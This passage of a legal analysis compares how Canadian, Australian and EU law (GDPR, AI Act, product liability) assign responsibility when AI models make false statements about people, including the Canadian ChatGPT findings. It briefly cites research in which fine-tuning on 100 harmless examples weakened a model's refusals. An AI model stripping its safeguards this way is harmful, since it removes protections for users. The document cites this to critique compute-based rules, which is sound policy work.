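A deployer therefore can't hand its responsibility to a supplier. The Canadian regulator's *Guidance on assessing third-party service providers*, which was open for comment until 4 December 2026, tells organisations to find out where a supplier's training data came from, whether the technology has known accuracy problems, and whether the supplier wants to train on their data. It also tells them to consider the risk of becoming too dependent on one supplier to leave. These checks resemble those the EDPB expects of a controller,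 and a small customer would have the same trouble getting answers.

Canadian regulators have also applied privacy law to a developer. The federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on ChatGPT on 6 May 2026 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*). They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

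OpenAI argued that the laws did not cover answers that people generated for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, and OpenAI was running a commercial service. They held OpenAI accountable for collecting the training data and for disclosing information about people through its models. They also criticised it for launching ChatGPT without first establishing how accurate its answers about people were.

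OpenAI confirmed that it had never measured this for the two models. It later tested newer models on questions about people, without web search, and their accuracy ranged from 15.5 to 70 per cent, with an average of 41 per cent. GPT-5-Thinking did much better on a different test, writing short biographies, with an error rate of 3.7 per cent without web access and 1.0 per cent with it. But the newer tests used notable people, so they are weak evidence of how often a model invents something about a private citizen.

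The report sets out the steps behind the approach that OpenAI had described to Italy's Garante, of correcting errors where possible and otherwise blocking the information:

1. OpenAI checks that the information relates to the person making the request, then tests whether the model really produces it.
2. If the answer is wrong and OpenAI can't correct it by fine-tuning, it adds the person's name or other details to a blocklist, and filters check both questions and answers for them.
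3. More recently, it has also been able to prompt ChatGPT to search the web for current information before answering questions about that person.

OpenAI can now block a single false detail about a public figure and leave the rest of the answer intact. The regulators accepted that blocking might be the only workable alternative when the model itself can't be corrected. They also found a serious gap, because OpenAI does nothing if it can't establish that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. A man called John Smith who has been falsely accused of fraud could easily be left without help, as could others who share his name.

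The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved after OpenAI agreed to further measures, including plainer explanations of its training data, a notice before people's first chat without an account, and quarterly progress reports. OpenAI also said that it had used a tool to mask private individuals' names and contact details in the training data for its current models. Masking could do more than a notice to prevent a model from revealing someone's telephone number, but it gives less protection against an accusation that the model makes up after a user supplies the name.

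Canadian privacy regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models on information it had collected without consent, or show why it couldn't. Alberta and British Columbia found the consent problem unresolved because OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for scraped data. Quebec found both consent and data retention unresolved.

The provinces also differed on accuracy. Quebec requires information to be accurate only when a company uses it to make a decision about someone, and its regulator saw no evidence that ChatGPT had been used that way. A false accusation by ChatGPT in an ordinary conversation might therefore not breach Quebec's rule, although it could breach the federal one or the GDPR.

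The investigation didn't cover what API customers do with OpenAI's models, so it doesn't establish who controls a false statement the insurer's assistant generates. The insurer would clearly be responsible for the conversation it stores. A Canadian regulator could also find that the developer controls information its model adds, without first rejecting the developer's claim to be a processor. But the developer could still argue that it was handling everything on the insurer's behalf, much as it would in Europe.

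### Australia's rule of possession or control

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 has no separate set of duties for processors either. Many of its rules apply to an organisation that *holds* personal information, meaning it possesses or controls a record containing the information. Two companies can hold the same information at once. If the insurer kept a log of the false accusation and the developer stored a copy for 30 days, each could have to take reasonable steps to correct the information it held.

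That gives the developer a duty for its stored copy even if the insurer made all the decisions. As under the GDPR, a general accuracy principle is a better basis for demanding a filter. Australia's principle requires organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that information is accurate when they use or disclose it. This would still leave open whether the developer, the insurer or both had disclosed the accusation to the customer.

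### How closely these rules follow the ability to fix

If the five approaches applied to the insurer's case, they would probably produce these results:

| Approach | Developer's likely position | What it would mean for the accused man |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy act | Service provider, if it has the right contract | The insurer answers his request; the developer may improve the model |
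| California's capability test | Possibly an outsider to the conversation | No claim, because he took no part in it |
| South Korea's guidelines | A company that builds its own model | Both companies should offer feasible remedies |
| Canada's rule of control | Possibly accountable for what the model adds | He might have a claim against both companies |
| Australia's rule of possession or control | Holder of any conversation it stores | Correction of the stored copy, and perhaps a filter |

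South Korea's guidelines are designed to match duties to abilities most closely, because they start with what each company can change. Canada provides the best evidence of a regulator applying such an approach to a real model. Its investigators examined what OpenAI could have tested before launch and what it could fix afterwards. But OpenAI also ran the service, and Italy's authority had little difficulty treating it as the controller in the same situation. Canada's rule would have a clear advantage over the European one only if a regulator applied it to a developer whose model was used through someone else's product.

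Bill C-36, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and allow fines of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of global revenue. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), it would expressly require service providers to safeguard personal information and to tell the organisation in control of it about breaches. A developer could then argue, as it can in Europe, that its duty is to provide security to its customers, who are themselves responsible to everyone else for accuracy. Parliament had not decided on the bill by mid-September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

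## European laws that place duties on makers: the AI Act and product liability

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, binds only controllers, and Recital 78 only encourages technology makers to ensure that their customers can comply. A developer may therefore have no GDPR duty for the insurer's assistant if it sells the software company a copy of its model and never receives a request or an answer.

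Germany's data protection authorities described this gap in a 2019 evaluation of the GDPR (published in English by LfD Niedersachsen, Lower Saxony's authority). One of their examples is a front-door lock opened with a phone app, which exchanges data with the lock's maker outside Europe. A business that installs the lock becomes responsible for processing it can't see. If a family installs it, the household exemption applies and, according to the authorities, nobody is responsible under the GDPR. That slightly overstates the gap, because a maker that uses the data for its own purposes would be a controller. But it is true of a maker that only designs the lock and receives no data.

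### Proposals to bind manufacturers

The German authorities proposed adding "producers" to the GDPR alongside controllers and processors. Producers would have to design their products so that customers could meet their own duties "without having to make unreasonable modifications". On request, they would also have to give customers information for their processing records and breach notices. Producers that caused damage, even partly, would be liable to the people affected and to their customers.

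The liability rule would help the man whom the insurer's assistant accused of fraud, because he could sue the developer without first proving that it was a controller. The rest of the draft would help him less, because the producer's duty to supply information doesn't extend to requests for correction and the design duty doesn't clearly require repairs after a sale. The authorities also meant to leave enforcement to consumer protection law and possibly competition law, so they might not themselves have been able to order a developer to change its model.

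In April 2026 the German consumer federation vzbv proposed almost the same text in its paper *Digital Omnibus*. Its version replaced the old definition of a producer with the new Product Liability Directive's definition of a manufacturer, which clearly covers software. The federation argued that manufacturers often decide a product's architecture and default settings, while controllers answer for the result.

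The idea also has political support in Germany. In its *German proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025), the government asked the European Commission to examine whether manufacturers and suppliers could be responsible for their products' compliance, at least for what the products do by default. However, it listed this for a later review rather than among the amendments it wanted immediately. Inside Privacy's *German Government Proposes GDPR Reform to Shift Responsibility to Manufacturers* reports that the government returned to the idea in its modernisation agenda of 4 December 2025.

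Eight days later, the conference of German data protection authorities (DSK) backed it in a resolution, *DSGVO-Reform* (2025). The DSK wants manufacturers to issue declarations of conformity that customers can use to show their own compliance. It would also extend to processors the duty to provide privacy-friendly default settings. That duty would then cover a developer that runs a closed model for business customers, but a default such as deleting conversations after a week doesn't make the model's answers more accurate. In June 2026, the state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) unanimously adopted a reform paper, *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (2026), which also addresses manufacturers' duties.

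Supporters mainly argue that fixing a fault once, at its source, is more efficient. BvD (2025), the German association of data protection officers, quotes a panellist who said it makes no sense to burden millions of companies with duties that a few thousand suppliers could meet much more efficiently. This argument is especially strong for foundation models, because thousands of deployers may depend on one developer.

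The maker of a payroll program knows roughly what its customers will do with it, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or assess insurance claims. The developer therefore couldn't meet a duty to make every use compliant, but a duty limited to default settings might not cover the invented conviction.

The DSK expects the extra burden on manufacturers to be small because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already imposes most of it. That seems reasonable for an insecure door lock. But the Act is about cybersecurity, and a secure model can still generate false statements about people.

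Another concern is duplication. Frankfurt School's *Appendix to the position paper* (2026) supports certification for manufacturers but objects that the AI Act and the GDPR already impose overlapping duties for AI output. It notes that the Commission did not adopt Germany's certification proposal in the Digital Omnibus. Many governments are also reluctant to rewrite the GDPR. Agence Europe's *Germany is only member country determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR* describes a Council document in which eight of nine member states, all but Germany, opposed a complete reopening. Adding a new role to the GDPR would be a substantial change, although these states were not necessarily objecting to duties on manufacturers.

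### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on makers. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the Act as product-safety regulation that takes individual rights into account, whereas the GDPR directly protects the right to data protection. A company's role under the AI Act depends on whether it makes, supplies or uses an AI system or model, regardless of whether it handles personal data or decides why to process it.

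| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content |
| Provider of an AI system | A company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name | For high-risk systems: risk management, accuracy, human oversight, logging and an assessment before release |
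| Deployer | An organisation that uses a system in its work | For high-risk systems: follow the instructions, assign human oversight, keep logs for at least six months, suspend use if the system presents a risk |

In the insurer's case, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The software company is probably the provider of the assistant, and the insurer is probably its deployer. But if the insurer ordered the assistant and put it into service under its own name, the insurer may be the provider as well.

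These labels have few consequences for the accused man, because most of the AI Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses. The list of these uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not an assistant that answers questions about car accidents. The Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems therefore doesn't apply to the assistant. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't help the man, who wasn't a customer and never dealt with the assistant.

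The rules for general-purpose models do apply to the developer. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones, must also test them, assess and reduce Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Commission can require a provider to comply and, if an evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

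Authorities can thus demand changes from a developer without first establishing whose purposes it serves. However, the systemic risks are dangers such as help with chemical weapons or large cyberattacks, and a false statement about one driver is far less serious. The software company can complain to the Commission's AI Office if the developer breaks its duties, for example by supplying inadequate documentation. Better documentation might reveal that the model tends to invent criminal records, but it wouldn't stop the model from inventing them.

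Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act largely assigns duties according to control. Developers control the design and the training data, while deployers control who uses a system and whether a person checks the results. He cites the lighter rules for open models as an example, since developers who release the weights lose control over later uses.

That explains only part of the exemption. A developer of open weights can't supervise every copy, but it knows as much about how it trained its model as a closed-model developer does. Yet the AI Act excuses it from most of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

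### When a company that changes a system becomes its provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, which has nothing to do with Article 25 of the GDPR, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made. This happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

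An employer that buys a general AI office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants could become a provider under the last of these rules. It would then need to manage risks, test accuracy and prepare technical documentation. A small firm may not realise that it has taken on these duties by writing a few instructions.

The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and give it the necessary information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the supplier's terms include this restriction, the employer can end up with a provider's duties and much less help in meeting them.

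A different test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose *model*. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much computing power the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification, so it can add to the original documentation instead of rewriting it.

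Very few companies that fine-tune models will reach this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model processes in training. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each and runs through them three times. That takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or some 33 million times too few to make the company a provider.

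Yet Guo and colleagues badly weakened this model's refusals with just 100 harmless examples. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Teichmann suggests considering how far the behaviour has changed, or whether the company has adapted the model for a high-risk use. His first suggestion would cover the weakened refusals, but companies would have to test their modified models to find out whether they count as providers.

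The compute threshold doesn't exempt such a company from the rules on AI systems. If the company fine-tunes the model inside a high-risk product, the change may be a substantial modification of that product.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in 2026, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* noted that it would delay some of the AI Act's provisions. The main dates for providers and deployers are:

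| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

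The delay means that for another year, an employer using a biased recruitment tool has to rely mainly on the GDPR, discrimination law and its contract with the supplier.

### A hosted hiring tool and an installed credit score

An employer might use a recruitment tool that a software company runs on its own servers. The employer uploads CVs, decides which qualifications matter and tells the company when to delete the files. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller and the company is its processor.

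If the tool marks down applicants with foreign names, the employer must answer their complaints under the GDPR. The software company has no direct duty under Article 25 of the GDPR to redesign the tool. But under the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The software company will have that duty from December 2027, even if the employer never asks for a repair.

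Suppose a bank installs a credit-scoring system on its own servers, and the supplier never sees any customer data. The bank is the deployer under the AI Act and the controller under the GDPR. The supplier is the provider under the AI Act but has no role under the GDPR in the bank's processing. If the supplier discovers that the system rejects people because of a programming error, the AI Act still requires the supplier to correct it. The AI Act therefore closes the gap that Recital 78 leaves, but only for high-risk systems.

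A deployer isn't always a controller. An accountancy firm that uses an AI tool to run a client's payroll may be the tool's deployer but a processor of the employees' data, because it handles that data on the client's behalf.

Companies have been waiting for official guidance on such combinations. The EDPB is working on joint guidelines with the Commission's AI Office, according to *DMA and GDPR*, published by Croatia's data protection authority, AZOP. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported that a consultation draft with practical examples would follow in the coming months (*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, 2026). An EDPB legal officer later told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover transparency and other subjects, and the IAPP thought a final version might be ready by the end of the year.

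No draft appears to have come out by early December 2026, so there is still no joint position on how the AI Act's providers and deployers correspond to controllers and processors. The most useful addition would be an example of a developer running a closed model for someone else's product. The guidelines would not help the insurer if they only repeated that a provider may be a controller or a processor depending on the facts.

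### Product liability and the ability to supply updates

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers compensate people for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Danda notes that some describe liability reform as a third wave of digital regulation, after new EU rules on contracts and data.

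Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

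The person harmed must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This could be very hard if only the developer understands how the model works. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

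The directive also comes closer than the GDPR to a test of who can fix a product. A product is within the *manufacturer's control* if the manufacturer modifies it, updates it or adds a component, or allows someone else to do so. It is also within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, itself or through another company. The developer of a closed model can do this as long as it runs the model.

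Suppose a pharmacy launches a medicines assistant in January 2027, using a closed model. In March the model's developer updates it, and it starts to confuse two drugs. The developer discovers this in April but doesn't correct it. In May a customer follows the assistant's advice, takes the wrong dose and ends up in hospital.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The developer can't use this defence if the defect came from its own update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The model is a component of the assistant, so the customer could have claims against both the developer and the company that made the assistant. Each would be liable to her for the full damage, and neither could limit that liability through its contract with the other.

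This gives the developer a good financial reason to correct the model in April, but the customer gains no right to a correction, because the directive doesn't itself require manufacturers to supply updates.

The developer might also argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed harmful advice about treating pain with grated horseradish. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, from its rules. But a chatbot produces its advice on request, and the fault lies in how the software works. A court could well treat bad advice from a medicines assistant as a defect, although the Court of Justice has not yet decided such a case.

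The rule on control is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a court would have to decide whether publishing a corrected version that nobody has to install counts as an ability to supply updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could meet this test even if it used too little computing power to count under the AI Act.

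### Which losses the directive covers

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them, but a company that loses engineering drawings this way must rely on its contract or national law.

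Financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive. The accused man therefore couldn't use it to claim for the €10,000 he lost with the job offer or for the damage to his reputation. He might have a claim for depression if it was diagnosed and he could show that the assistant was defective and caused it.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. His other claims for compensation would depend on the GDPR and national law.

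### How the three laws apply to different harms

| Harm | GDPR | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant falsely accuses a man of fraud | Right to correction, but perhaps only from the deployer | No duty to correct the claim | No claim for reputation or lost income alone |
| A hiring tool marks down foreign names | Employer answers as controller | Provider of the tool must correct it from December 2027 | Discrimination alone not covered |
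| A medicines assistant recommends a harmful dose | Usually little help, because the advice itself is the problem | Depends on whether the assistant is high-risk | Makers of the assistant and the model may be liable |
| A model explains how to make a nerve agent | No personal data involved | Developer must assess and reduce the risk if the model has systemic risk | Only after an injury, and hard to prove |

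The AI Act is the best of the three at reaching developers directly. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its provider, even if a contract calls the developer a processor. The Commission can also demand changes to the model if the danger is serious enough. But the Act gives the person harmed no right to have a model corrected.

Product liability has the most suitable test of responsibility because it considers whether a company can still update its product. It is less useful for preventing harm, since a company can pay one claimant without fixing the fault. It also doesn't cover many of the harms that language models cause most easily, including false statements about people.

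The GDPR covers those statements and lets people demand a correction, but they may have to send the demand to a company that can't change the model. The vzbv amendments would partly address this by adding product liability's definition of a manufacturer to the GDPR. The accused man could then claim compensation from the developer for a lost job as well as for an injury. To get the model corrected, he would also need a rule requiring manufacturers to help with correction requests for as long as they could update the product.
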